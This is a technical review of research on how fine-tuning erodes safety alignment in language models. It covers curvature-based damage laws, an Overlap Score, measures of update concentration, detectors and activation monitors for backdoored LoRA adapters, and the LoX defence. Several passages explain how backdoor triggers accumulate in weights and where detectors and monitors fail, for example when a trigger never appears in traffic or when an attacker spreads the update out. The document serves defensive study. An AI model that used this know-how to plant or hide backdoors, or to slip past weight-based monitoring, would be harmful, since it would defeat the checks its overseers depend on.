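Doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16 in the second column and by 4 in the last. Both losses reach 0.5 at t = 1, so a researcher who tested only the finished models couldn't tell which process caused the damage.

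### Problems with the proof

The law covers only a limited period. With a leftover overlap of up to ε, the size of the movement in the sharp directions, weighted by their curvature, is at least

½γt² − √λ_max ε t − terms of order t³,

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of F. Springer's team omit the factor √λ_max in the main text and include it in the appendix. By the simpler version, the bound becomes positive once t exceeds about 2ε/γ, which is 0.01 in the example. The appendix version puts the threshold at 2√λ_max ε/γ, or 0.1. The theorem also applies only up to some time t₀, beyond which the higher-order terms may take over. Nothing in the three conditions guarantees that the threshold comes before t₀. The paper nevertheless states the fourth-power law for every t from 0 to t₀, which doesn't follow unless ε is zero.

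The formula also counts the curvature of the sharp directions twice. The paper states that the loss grows at least in proportion to λγ²t⁴, but the definition of γ already includes that curvature through F^½. The proof in the appendix ends with γ²t⁴, which is consistent with the definition. A factor of λ would belong in the formula only if γ measured the bending without the Fisher weighting. In the example, the extra factor would make the predicted damage 100 times too large.

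A more serious gap is that the quadratic formula leaves out terms of order ‖Δθ‖³. The model's distance from its starting point grows in proportion to t, so these terms may be as large as t³. When t is small, t³ is much larger than t⁴, so the error could exceed the effect the proof is meant to establish. The t³ terms disappear if the fine-tuning gradient has no first-order effect on the safe answers, but even then the loss can grow much more slowly than t⁴.

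A model with two weights shows how. Let the safety loss be ½(a − b²)² and the fine-tuning loss be −b − 2ab, with both weights starting at zero. (The safety loss is the exact divergence for a model whose output is normally distributed with mean a − b² and variance 1.) All three conditions hold, with λ = 1, ε = 0 and γ = 2, so the predicted loss is ½t⁴. Solving the equations for gradient flow gives

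a = sinh² t, b = sinh t cosh t, safety loss = ½ sinh⁸ t.

The loss therefore grows with roughly the eighth power of t. At t = 0.5 it is 0.0027, compared with a prediction of 0.031. Training bends towards a, the direction that was sharp at the start, but the valley of safe weights bends the same way, and the model stays close to the valley floor.

The appendix partly deals with this problem by letting the sharp directions rotate as the weights change. The rotation subtracts a term ρt² from the bound, where ρ depends on how fast the Fisher matrix changes. The main text calls such corrections constant-factor and lower-order, but this one is the same order as the ½γt² term that the result depends on. The appendix requires γ to exceed ρ, but the bound stays positive only if γ exceeds 2ρ. The two-weight model doesn't meet this condition because its sharp direction turns too quickly. Whether real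 chat models meet it is unknown, since Springer's team measured neither γ nor ρ.

The assumption that the aligned model is optimal matters too. Springer's team offer a weaker replacement, which requires that every small update satisfy

Δu ≥ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ − C‖Δθ‖³

for some constant C. This no longer requires the model to match the ideal answers exactly, but it still rules out any slope. If the model's safety could be improved at all to first order, a small step in that direction would make Δu negative by an amount proportional to the step's length, and the inequality would fail. If a released chat model has some slope left, fine-tuning can change its safety in either direction from the first step.

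Springer's team also conclude that defences based on projection will fail unless they track the sharp directions as these change. Their main theorem applies to a developer who checks the first gradient, finds little overlap and then trains without restriction. But it doesn't cover a defence that removes the sharp component from every step, because such a defence blocks the bending as well as the initial overlap. That defence could fail only if the sharp directions rotate or if damage occurs outside them.

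A later abstract by Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, including Springer (2026), is more cautious, though its title, *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, is unrelated. It keeps the fourth-power law but replaces the claim that alignment loss is an inherent property of gradient descent with "sufficient conditions" under which a fixed defence can fail.

### Evidence on how damage grows over time

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* does not measure the exponent. Its experiments compare models before and after fine-tuning, which gives only one point on each curve. A researcher could test the law by measuring the divergence on safe answers at many checkpoints saved during training. A 16-fold rise in the loss when t doubles would indicate the fourth power, while a fourfold rise would indicate the first-order regime.

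The coupling γ also looks measurable. Springer's team propose that developers estimate it before training as a warning, but elsewhere say the necessary curvature analysis takes too much computation. Computing the full Hessian does, but the condition needs only the product Hg. A researcher can approximate Hg by moving the weights slightly along g, recomputing the gradient, and dividing the change in the gradient by the size of the move. Comparing the result with the gradients of some safe answers would give a rough estimate of γ.

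Related experiments give the fourth-power law little support. Under the theory, movement into the sharp directions should start slowly and speed up, but Wang and colleagues found that movement along their danger directions was fastest near the start. Movement along a safety direction, obtained by training on preferences for safe answers, stayed near zero throughout. This pattern looks more like the first-order regime, although the danger directions may not match the sharp directions of the Fisher matrix.

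A different concern is that the quadratic formula overestimated damage in the small models of Watts and colleagues, and the overestimates grew with the amount of pretraining text. Springer's team need the formula to give a lower bound on damage, so it must not overestimate. Chat models go through far more pretraining, so the error could be larger in them, though a formula that is inaccurate for general text might still be accurate for refusals.

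A slow start followed by a sudden collapse can also occur without any curvature in the fine-tuning loss. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, track the probability S that a model gives an aligned answer. They derive how S responds to a small change in the scores from which the model computes its next-token probabilities. At each point in an answer, the response is proportional to

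p(1 − p) × (how far the change favours tokens typical of aligned answers over tokens typical of the others),

where p is the probability that the answer will turn out aligned. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.0099 when p is 0.99, and 0.25 when p is 0.5. The same push therefore has about 25 times as much effect on an undecided model as on one that almost always refuses.

Suppose fine-tuning lowers the log-odds of refusing by 1 in each equal period of training. A model that starts by refusing 99% of harmful requests would then refuse 97%, 93%, 83%, 64% and 40% after successive periods. The refusal rate falls faster and faster at first, even though the log-odds fall at a constant rate. An accelerating rise in attack success is therefore no evidence for a fourth-power law.

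The two theories agree in one special case. If a model refused with complete certainty, p(1 − p) would be zero and the first-order effect would vanish, as it does when the starting model is assumed to be optimal. Huang's team instead assume that one training example's effect on the model's other answers stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. They tested how quickly models lose and relearn alignment, and found that models that had been aligned before regained it faster.

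Batra and colleagues derive another law, in which alignment erodes quadratically with the number of successive adaptations. The quadratic formula gives the same result if each adaptation moves the model equally far in the same direction. Their law doesn't contradict the fourth-power law, which describes erosion over time within a single fine-tune.

### How the Overlap Score works

The Overlap Score estimates ΔθᵀFΔθ for a finished update. Springer's team calculate it separately for each weight matrix because the full Fisher matrix is too large to store.

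They begin with 100 safe answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset of questions and answers with safety labels. For each answer they compute a gradient and flatten it into one long list of numbers. A random matrix whose entries are all 1 or −1 then compresses this list to 4,096 numbers. Averaging the products of the compressed gradients gives a Fisher matrix F̃ with 4,096 rows. They compress the update ΔW in the same way to get a vector z, and the score is

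OS = zᵀ F̃ z.

They average the results within each transformer block, the repeated unit from which the model is built. Written out in terms of the 100 compressed gradients g̃ᵢ, the score is

OS = (1/100) × Σᵢ (g̃ᵢ · z)².

Each product g̃ᵢ · z estimates, to first order, how much the update changes the log-probability of one safe answer. The score is the average of the squares of these products, so an update that makes safe answers more likely gets the same score as one that makes them less likely by the same amount. This wouldn't matter for a model that was already optimal, since any change would make it worse, but for a real model, additional safety training could receive a high score.

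The compression adds noise that typically gives even perpendicular vectors a cosine of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. If an update's true overlap with the gradients is smaller than this, its score mostly reflects its length and the gradients' lengths. Averaging over more answers doesn't remove the effect, because squaring makes every error positive. Comparing the score with the update's length alone would show how much the Fisher matrix adds.

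F̃ is an empirical Fisher matrix, the shortcut that Kunstner and colleagues warned about, because the answers used to calculate it come from a dataset rather than from the model. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) calls this form standard in continual learning research but repeats the warning that it can be a poor approximation.

Springer's team also use F̃ to check the condition of low-rank sensitivity. They plot its eigenvalues for every type of weight matrix and find that they drop steeply. The method guarantees part of this drop, because a matrix made from 100 gradients can't have more than 100 non-zero eigenvalues. At least 3,996 of the 4,096 must therefore be zero for any model and any set of answers. A steep drop among the first 100 would be informative, but a convincing test needs many more answers than dimensions, or a comparison with answers unrelated to safety.

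Such a comparison matters because a direction can be as sharp for everything else as it is for refusals. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for safety-specific directions in five Llama and Qwen models. They took the strongest directions of the update that had turned each base model into an aligned one, and kept only the part of a later fine-tune that lay along them. Compared with random directions that held an equal share of the update, these directions preserved more mathematical ability after mathematics training and more harmfulness after harmful training. They conclude that the directions strongly affect behaviour in general. They didn't use the Fisher matrix, whose sharp directions could be more specific to safety, but Springer's team don't test for that.

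### The Overlap Score on seven datasets

Springer's team fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven datasets, using full fine-tuning and LoRA. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the harmfulness of the models' answers to 520 AdvBench requests on a scale from 1 to 5.

Three of the datasets are benign: SamSum, a set of dialogues to summarise, and random sets of 100 examples each from Alpaca and GSM8K. Pure Bad contains 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. Springer's team label the remaining three "seemingly benign". Alpaca Top 100 consists of ordinary Alpaca examples that other researchers selected because their gradients on Llama-2-7B-Chat resembled those of harmful data. The other two contain 100 examples each, one of risky financial advice and the other of bad medical advice.

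| Training data | Qwen, full | Llama, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| SamSum | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca Random 100 | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K Random 100 | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca Top 100 | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
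| Pure Bad | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

Springer's team write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but their table has two small exceptions. Llama's rating fell from 1.11 to 1.10 after LoRA training on SamSum, and by the same amount after LoRA training on GSM8K.

Under full fine-tuning, the Overlap Score separated most of the harmful updates from the benign ones. The two bad-advice datasets scored similarly to Pure Bad, and the benign datasets scored substantially lower. This is a good result for a measure that requires no harmful answers from the fine-tuned model. However, it requires the finished update, so a developer has to train the model first.

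The exception was Alpaca Top 100, whose scores didn't stand out clearly from those of the benign datasets. This is the most important case in the experiment for finding dangerous updates from benign data. A developer could find the harmful financial and medical advice by reading the examples, but Alpaca Top 100 contains only ordinary instructions. Full fine-tuning on it still raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70, compared with 1.76 for a random Alpaca sample of the same size. Springer's team suggest that noise from the compression or the variety of the Alpaca examples may explain why its scores didn't stand out.

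GSM8K is a related problem on Qwen. Full fine-tuning on 100 mathematics problems gave a harmfulness rating of 3.42, closer to the 3.68 of Alpaca Top 100 than to the 2.15 of SamSum. Springer's team report low scores for benign datasets in general. If GSM8K's score was also low, it matched the dataset's benign label better than the model's behaviour. The high rating also conflicts with the results of Cao and colleagues, who found that GSM8K barely reduced refusals in most of their larger models.

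The Overlap Score didn't clearly track harmfulness after LoRA training. Springer's team suspects that LoRA introduces new dominant directions that a Fisher matrix computed on the original model doesn't capture.

Even the successful results test only part of the theory. The Overlap Score uses the quadratic formula for damage, which applies whether the update overlapped with the sharp directions from the first step or the fine-tuning path bent towards them later, so the score can't be used to tell which happened.

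### Curvature and forgetting in a 70-million-weight model

*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* (ICML 2026) gives more direct evidence that curvature can erase a learned behaviour. The study fine-tuned Pythia-70M, a small research model, and then trained it further on pretraining data. This second phase, called "reversion", tends to undo what the model learned during fine-tuning.

For each step δ of the reversion phase, the study split the change in the fine-tuning loss into the two terms of the quadratic formula, gᵀδ and ½ δᵀHδ, where g and H are now the gradient and Hessian of the loss on the fine-tuned behaviour. The gᵀδ term is large when the new training directly opposes the behaviour. If the gradient of the new training loss is perpendicular to g, a plain gradient step makes this term zero, but the curvature term can still raise the loss.

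The study varied the proportion of fine-tuning data in a training mixture otherwise made up of pretraining data. This proportion, called "concentration" in the study, is unrelated to the singular values of an update. As it rose, the curvature part became more important, and curvature along the reversion steps rose steadily. Narrow fine-tuning therefore left the new behaviour at a point that was sharp in the direction later training took.

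These results support the claim that an update can do harm through curvature even when gradients don't directly conflict. They don't show that the fine-tuning path bends towards sharp directions, because the curvature belongs to the behaviour being lost, not to the new task. The model is also small, with about a twenty-fourth as many weights as the smaller of the two models Springer's team tested. The experiment tracked the loss on fine-tuning data, not refusals of harmful requests.

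## The view that a concentrated update is a warning sign

The Overlap Score needs gradients computed on safe answers, whereas the singular values of an update need only the weights before and after fine-tuning. Researchers use singular values to support three separate claims:

- An unusually concentrated update is suspicious.
- An update's strongest directions reveal what the model learned, however concentrated the update is.
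- Alignment lies in a few strong directions of the update that turned a base model into an aligned one, and later fine-tuning must leave those directions intact.

Evidence for one claim does little to support the others. For example, a monitor can work well along an update's strongest directions even if harmful updates are no more concentrated than harmless ones.

### Four measures of concentration

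Let σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … be the singular values of an update ΔW. Direction i holds a share

pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ²

of the update's squared size. Four common measures turn these shares into a single number:

- The top-direction share is p₁.
- The stable rank is 1/p₁.
- The participation ratio is 1/Σpᵢ².
- The spectral entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, and its exponential acts as a count of directions.

A concentrated update has a high top share and low values of the other three measures. If the singular values are 3, 1, 1 and 1, their squares are 9, 1, 1 and 1, so the top share is 9/12, or 75%.

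| Singular values | Top share | Stable rank | Participation ratio | Exponential of spectral entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 75% | 1.33 | 1.71 | 2.31 |
| Four equal values | 25% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| One of 10 and 900 of 1 | 10% | 10 | 92 | 631 |

The last row shows how much the measures can differ for the same matrix. The stable rank depends only on the strongest direction, while the entropy gives much more weight to the long tail of weak ones. Real updates also have a strong direction and a long tail. When Altaf fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on instructions, the top direction held 4.2% of the squared size on average. The stable rank was about 10% of its maximum and the participation ratio 38%. Whether these values are unusual depends on the values for random noise and harmless training.

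The names and formulas also vary between papers. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) uses "participation ratio" for the exponential of the entropy. Other studies calculate the shares from unsquared singular values, which lowers the top share in the first row from 75% to 50%.

LoRA limits the number of directions in an update, which restricts all of these numbers. In a rank-16 update, the top share can't be below 6.25% and the stable rank can't exceed 16. *Calibrating and Rotating* (2025) found consistently higher singular-value entropy after full fine-tuning than after LoRA. A threshold chosen for one method would therefore misclassify updates from the other.

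### Why a narrow behaviour might need few directions

The argument for suspicion is clearest for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes training as adding up many small changes to a matrix. Each change pairs the input pattern at one position in the text with the error signal there. If a trigger always produces the same input pattern and calls for the same response, its changes point in the same direction and accumulate.

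Suppose each of 1,000 training examples contributes one change of length 1. Thirty contain the trigger, and their identical changes add up to a single direction of strength 30. If the other 970 changes are perpendicular to it and to one another, each adds a direction of strength 1. The backdoor then holds

30² / (30² + 970) = 48%

of the squared size, although it appears in only 3% of the examples.

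In real training, ordinary examples also have things in common, such as the format of the answers, so their changes can accumulate too and make a harmless update concentrated. The argument also has little bearing on benign fine-tuning that weakens refusals. Alpaca has no trigger and no single response to learn, so there is no obvious reason for its updates to be more concentrated than those from GSM8K, a narrower dataset. Yet Cao and colleagues found that Alpaca weakened refusals far more than GSM8K did.

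The idea that strong directions produce most of the visible change has better support. In *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two LoRA updates from the same base model, one on tasks with short, direct solutions and one on tasks that need several steps. They split each update into its 16 strongest directions and the remaining tail, then added each part to the base model separately. Adding only the tail left the model's behaviour close to where it started, while adding only the strong directions produced the visible change. When they combined the strong directions of one update with the tail of the other, the model behaved more like the one whose update had supplied the strong directions.

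The weaker directions still mattered during training. When Zhang's team restricted learning to the strong directions, the model improved, but less than it did with unrestricted training, especially on unfamiliar tasks. None of these experiments measured refusals, and a few directions can carry most of the change in both harmless and harmful updates.

### A detector for backdoored LoRA adapters

Developers share LoRA updates as small files called adapters, which a user attaches to an unchanged base model. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, built a detector on the premise that backdoored adapters are unusually concentrated. It examines the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) in one layer. For each matrix it calculates:

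- the largest singular value
- the length of the update
- the top share, from unsquared singular values
- the entropy of those unsquared shares
- the kurtosis of the update's entries, which is high when a few individual weights change far more than the rest

Logistic regression combines the resulting 20 numbers into a score between 0 and 1. Puertolas Merenciano's team trained separate detectors for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. The training set for each detector had 400 benign adapters (50 from each of eight public datasets) and 100 poisoned ones, and the test set had 50 new adapters of each kind. All three detectors classified every test adapter correctly.

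A detector that flags none of 50 benign adapters could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. On a hub with 10,000 benign adapters, that rate would mean about 580 false alarms.

The team also tested each feature alone on the calibration adapters. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), averaged over the four matrices. AUC is the chance that a feature ranks a random poisoned adapter as more suspicious than a random benign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

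| Feature | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 0.639 | 0.651 | 0.619 |
| Length of the update | 0.606 | 0.597 | 0.570 |
| Top share | 0.832 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| Entropy | 0.820 | 0.748 | 0.823 |
| Kurtosis | 0.831 | 0.979 | 0.786 |

Concentration is informative here, but neither measure of it is close to perfectly accurate. The best feature for Llama is kurtosis, which doesn't measure concentration in the singular values. The figures are also somewhat inflated, because the team treated either high or low values of each feature as suspicious, depending on which worked better for that matrix.

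The test adapters closely resembled the calibration ones. Both sets used LoRA of rank 16 in layer 21, the same two triggers, and poisoning rates of 1%, 3% and 5%. The benign test adapters were trained on four of the eight calibration datasets, with new random seeds. Adapters from unknown sources vary much more. For example, Petrowitsch and colleagues' LoRA backdoor had rank 8 and covered every linear layer. The choice of layer also matters. Puertolas Merenciano's team obtained 0.79 at layer 21 but only 0.07 at layer 9 on a combined measure of how well benign and poisoned adapters separate.

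Other backdoor studies don't consistently support treating concentration as a warning sign. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), the size of the updates separated poisoned from clean adapters, while most measures of concentration did little better than chance. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector and doesn't try to spread the update out.

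The evidence is even thinner for accidental harm. Every poisoned adapter in this benchmark learned to give a fixed response to a trigger. The detector treated adapters trained on Alpaca and Dolly as benign by definition, even though training on either dataset can weaken a model's refusals. A detector calibrated on these labels would learn to pass the kind of update that a developer worried about benign fine-tuning wants to find.

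### Watching a model along its strongest update directions

Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor uses the singular values only to choose which directions to watch, not to judge whether an update is concentrated. In each layer, they take the weight difference for the output matrices of the attention block and the feed-forward block, which both write into the model's running internal state. They keep the 20 strongest output patterns from each, which gives 1,280 directions in a model with 32 layers.

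While the model handles ordinary requests, the monitor measures the cosine between the model's internal state at each token and each chosen direction. It records the lowest and highest values so far for each direction. If a request pushes any value outside its range, the monitor raises an alarm and widens the range to include the new value.

This design limits the false-alarm rate. If n requests come from the same unchanging source, the latest has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this bound falls to 1% after 256,000 requests, though the actual rate is lower when one request sets several records.

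Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models with backdoors that switch off refusals. They used two public collections of chat conversations as ordinary traffic.

| Backdoored models | Triggered requests caught | False alarms on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four trigger designs | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| LoRA, several triggers at once | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning, two trigger designs | 100% | 0.56–0.59% |
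| Full fine-tuning, several triggers at once | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning on poisoned feedback | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Their summary gives a detection range of 93% to 100%, which leaves out the 66.7% result. They attribute that result to trigger words that were common in ordinary traffic and so already fell within the normal range. Other trigger words gave much better results.

Zhong and Raghunathan also tested the monitor on three models trained to suppress particular knowledge or harmful content. It flagged 91% of responses about the suppressed topic in one model and 95% in another, but only 36% in the third, Zephyr-RMU. In some of these models, editing the internal state along the chosen directions partly restored what training had suppressed, which is evidence that the directions influence behaviour and are not merely correlated with it.

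The most revealing direction is not always the strongest. In one backdoored model, the twelfth-strongest direction of the attention output in layer 4 cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it. Top share and stable rank depend only on the first direction, so neither would show that the twelfth was important.

Zhong and Raghunathan also used the directions to audit three released chat models. They ran a million conversations through each, and GPT-5.1 described what the most extreme conversations along each direction had in common. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 descriptions mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo 7B and two for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen also used emoji more often, in 50% of its answers to suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. The descriptions matched the training data less closely. At least 1.7% of a sample of OLMo's fine-tuning examples concerned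 politics, but none of its directions had a political description.

The main limitation is that neither the monitor nor the audit can detect a behaviour unless it occurs in the traffic, so a backdoor goes unnoticed if no request contains its trigger. The published tests also concern deliberate backdoors and suppressed knowledge, so they don't show that the monitor can distinguish a benign fine-tune that weakened refusals from one that left them intact.

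### Reading the directions without traffic

Later studies try to do without traffic by translating the strongest directions into words. Petrowitsch's team planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and trained one of them in two ways. They also trained a variant of each model that was meant to leave less trace in ordinary answers, for 12 settings in all. For each direction, they estimated which words it would make the model more likely to output. The best version of the method ranked a word related to the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. However, the researchers chose those words in advance, and an auditor wouldn't know what to look for.

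One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. Petrowitsch's team compared this model with a control trained to refuse the same prompts, trigger included. Under LoRA, refusal words such as "sorry" ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model. The strongest directions indicated that training had affected refusals, but not whether it had weakened them.

Reversing the signs of both the input and output singular vectors leaves their product unchanged, so the output vector alone doesn't indicate whether the model will use a word more or less. An update that strengthens refusals and one that weakens them can share a strong direction.

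In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026), a language model read a one-page summary of the words that an update affected most. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes of a 270-million-weight model and 7 of 320 clean ones. The summary drew partly on the update's strongest directions. In three updates that Bulut examined during development, however, the top 16 directions of a typical feed-forward output matrix held only 15% to 19% of the squared change, so the summary also included the effect of the whole change to the last feed-forward block.

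The same reviewer flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters, so having few directions evidently doesn't make an update easier to read.

Strong directions may also come from the base model rather than the new data. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, scored every word or word piece in the vocabulary by how strongly a weight update acts on it. For two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model, the scores correlated at 0.78. Khilar attributes this to dominant directions that all fine-tunes of a base model share. Once Khilar subtracted what was normal for clean fine-tunes, the method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models.

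The weights that reveal a behaviour, however, may not be the ones that cause it. When Khilar restored every weight that the method examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. A developer who removed the suspicious part of an update could therefore leave the behaviour in place.

### LoX and the directions of the alignment update

In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) study a different update, the one that turned a base model into an aligned model. They argue that this update's strongest directions make the model safe and that later fine-tuning weakens that safety by counteracting them.

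Let A be the alignment update to one matrix and F the later fine-tuning update. Let P be the projection onto the k strongest output patterns of A, which Perin's team call the safety subspace. They compare the part of the update inside this subspace before and after fine-tuning:

R_align = ‖PA‖ / ‖A‖ and R_ft = ‖P(A + F)‖ / ‖A + F‖.

A ratio R_ft / R_align well below 1 is supposed to indicate that fine-tuning has eroded safety. To test this, Llama-2-7B was aligned with four different amounts of preference data, and each version was then fine-tuned on GSM8K. Before fine-tuning, each version's attack success rate on 100 AdvBench requests was 0% or 1%. The table uses the ten strongest directions.

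| Alignment examples | R_align | R_ft | Ratio | Attack success after GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22,500 | 0.431 | 0.170 | 0.39 | 53% |
| 32,800 | 0.406 | 0.182 | 0.45 | 32% |
| 45,000 | 0.471 | 0.219 | 0.46 | 36% |
| 65,600 | 0.387 | 0.218 | 0.56 | 15% |

Higher ratios mostly go with lower attack success, but there are only four models. The paper also reports the first model's attack success inconsistently, as 53% in this table, 33% in the main text and 47% in a later comparison. If 33% is correct, the three models with the lowest ratios have almost the same attack success.

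A falling ratio doesn't require fine-tuning to counteract anything. Suppose F is perpendicular to A and lies entirely outside the safety subspace. The part inside the subspace stays the same, but the total update gets longer, so

R_ft / R_align = ‖A‖ / √(‖A‖² + ‖F‖²).

If F is as long as A, the ratio falls to 0.71 without any loss in the safety directions.

The published numbers fit this simpler account well. For the model with 65,600 alignment examples, a random update 1.5 times as long as A, added to a matrix with 4,096 rows, would give an R_ft of about 0.22 for 10 directions, 0.36 for 100 and 0.53 for 500. Perin's team measured 0.218, 0.369 and 0.531. The factor of 1.5 was chosen to match the first figure, but the other two follow from it. An update of that length is plausible, since the learning rate for GSM8K was ten times the rate for alignment. To show counteraction, the team would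 need to report how much of F points against A inside the subspace.

The ratio can also conflict with the view that concentrated updates are a warning sign. A long, spread-out fine-tune dilutes the alignment update and lowers the ratio, which counts as a warning under LoX, but a detector that flags concentrated updates would pass the same fine-tune.

Perin's team have better evidence that a few directions are enough to produce refusals. They added only the strongest directions of the alignment update to the base model and measured attack success. Six directions per matrix restored the safety of the Llama model aligned on the most data, and three were enough for the others they tested. Ponkshe and colleagues found that the strongest directions of an alignment update also affect general abilities, so these directions are not necessarily specific to safety.

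The remedy, low-rank extrapolation or LoX, strengthens these directions before the model is released:

W_LoX = W_base + A + α PA.

With α = 1.25, the chosen directions become 2.25 times as strong. The method requires no training, but it does require the weights of both the base model and the aligned one. With six directions, attack success for the Llama model with the most alignment data changed as follows:

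| Fine-tuning data | Without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 11% | 0% |
| Dolly | 52% | 7% |
| Alpaca | 32% | 9% |
| Ten examples training the model to obey absolutely | 84.3% | 42.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 63% | 9% |

After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the model's accuracy on mathematics was almost the same with LoX (36.5%) as without it (37.1%). But before any fine-tuning, LoX lowered the model's helpfulness rating from 2.08 to 1.79 on a five-point scale, and stronger extrapolation led to meaningless answers.

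The large reductions on Dolly and Alpaca are good evidence that the strongest alignment directions can protect refusals during benign fine-tuning. Strengthening the whole alignment update worked less well. Against the obedience data, attack success never fell below 51% with the whole update, but it fell to 7.3% with the 100 strongest directions. So the choice of directions seems to matter, not just the length of the alignment update.

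The protection was less reliable in other models. When Mistral-7B with the larger alignment set was fine-tuned on Alpaca, LoX reduced attack success only from 69% to 66%. When the Llama model with the least alignment data was fine-tuned on the obedience data, LoX raised attack success from 69.3% to 81.3%. Results also varied widely between repeated runs. The 42.3% in the table is the average of 12%, 38% and 77%.

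LoX is therefore more convincing as a defence than as a way to check a finished fine-tune. The four ratios come from different alignment runs followed by the same GSM8K training, so they don't test whether the ratio can distinguish a dangerous fine-tune from a harmless one. Perin and colleagues also compared R_ft with and without LoX across five fine-tuning datasets. LoX raised R_ft by similar amounts for Alpaca, Dolly and the 100 harmful examples, but reduced attack success by 23, 45 and 54 percentage points respectively.

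## The view that sharpness and concentration do not single out harmful updates

A check based only on an update's shape, or how concentrated it is, can work only if harmful updates differ in shape from harmless ones. Three studies give reasons to doubt that they do. Altaf compared ordinary updates with random noise. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for directions in the weights that serve only safety. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tried to repair harmful updates and to recognise them from their singular values. None of the three studies computed the curvature of a refusal loss, so they are stronger evidence against using concentration to identify harmful updates than against using sharpness.

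### Comparing updates with random noise

A stable rank of 100 means little until one knows what a matrix without any structure would score. Altaf takes as a baseline the difference between two untrained copies of the same model with different random starting weights. For such noise, the stable rank of a matrix with m rows and n columns is close to

mn / (√m + √n)².

The stable rank of random noise is a quarter of the maximum in a square matrix, but 49% in the feed-forward matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which measure 4,864 by 896. An update with a stable rank at 30% of the maximum would therefore be less concentrated than noise in a square matrix and clearly more concentrated in the feed-forward matrices.

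The choice of measure matters even more. Altaf fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 instructions from a cleaned version of Alpaca and applied five measures to the same singular values:

| Measure, as a share of its maximum | Instruction update | Random noise | Update below noise by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions at least 1% as strong as the strongest | 97.3% | 99.6% | 2% |
| Effective rank, based on entropy | 81.6% | 92.8% | 12% |
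| Directions needed to hold 90% of the squared size | 54.1% | 71.6% | 24% |
| Participation ratio | 38.1% | 75.4% | 49% |
| Stable rank | 9.7% | 43.6% | 78% |

By the first measure, fine-tuning looks almost like noise. By the last, it looks highly structured. Both are correct, because a count gives the update's long tail of weak directions as much weight as its few strong ones. Three of the measures, or close relatives of them, belong to one family,

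R_α = (Σᵢ pᵢ^α)^(1/(1−α)),

where pᵢ is direction i's share of the squared size. Setting α to 0 counts the directions, 2 gives the participation ratio, and the limit as α grows is the stable rank. A researcher who picks α has largely picked the size of the gap.

Noise is also a weak baseline. Even the pretrained weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B have a stable rank of only 17.8% of the maximum. Altaf also found that one released fine-tune of OLMo 2 1B doesn't descend from the main released version of its base model. The difference between those two models has a stable rank of 7.7% of the maximum, compared with 8.0% for the true update. A low stable rank therefore isn't even evidence that one model came from the other.

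### Instructions, Wikipedia, code and scrambled text

The comparison between updates from different kinds of data is more important. Altaf trained Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M on instructions, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and the same Wikipedia articles with each article's words shuffled. For each model, the optimiser settings and number of training tokens were the same across datasets. The table gives stable rank as a share of its maximum.

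| Training data | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 9.7% | 2.5% |
| Wikipedia | 9.3% | 2.0% |
| Python code | 9.4% | 3.4% |
| Scrambled Wikipedia | 4.2% | 0.9% |
| Random noise | 43.6% | 35.4% |

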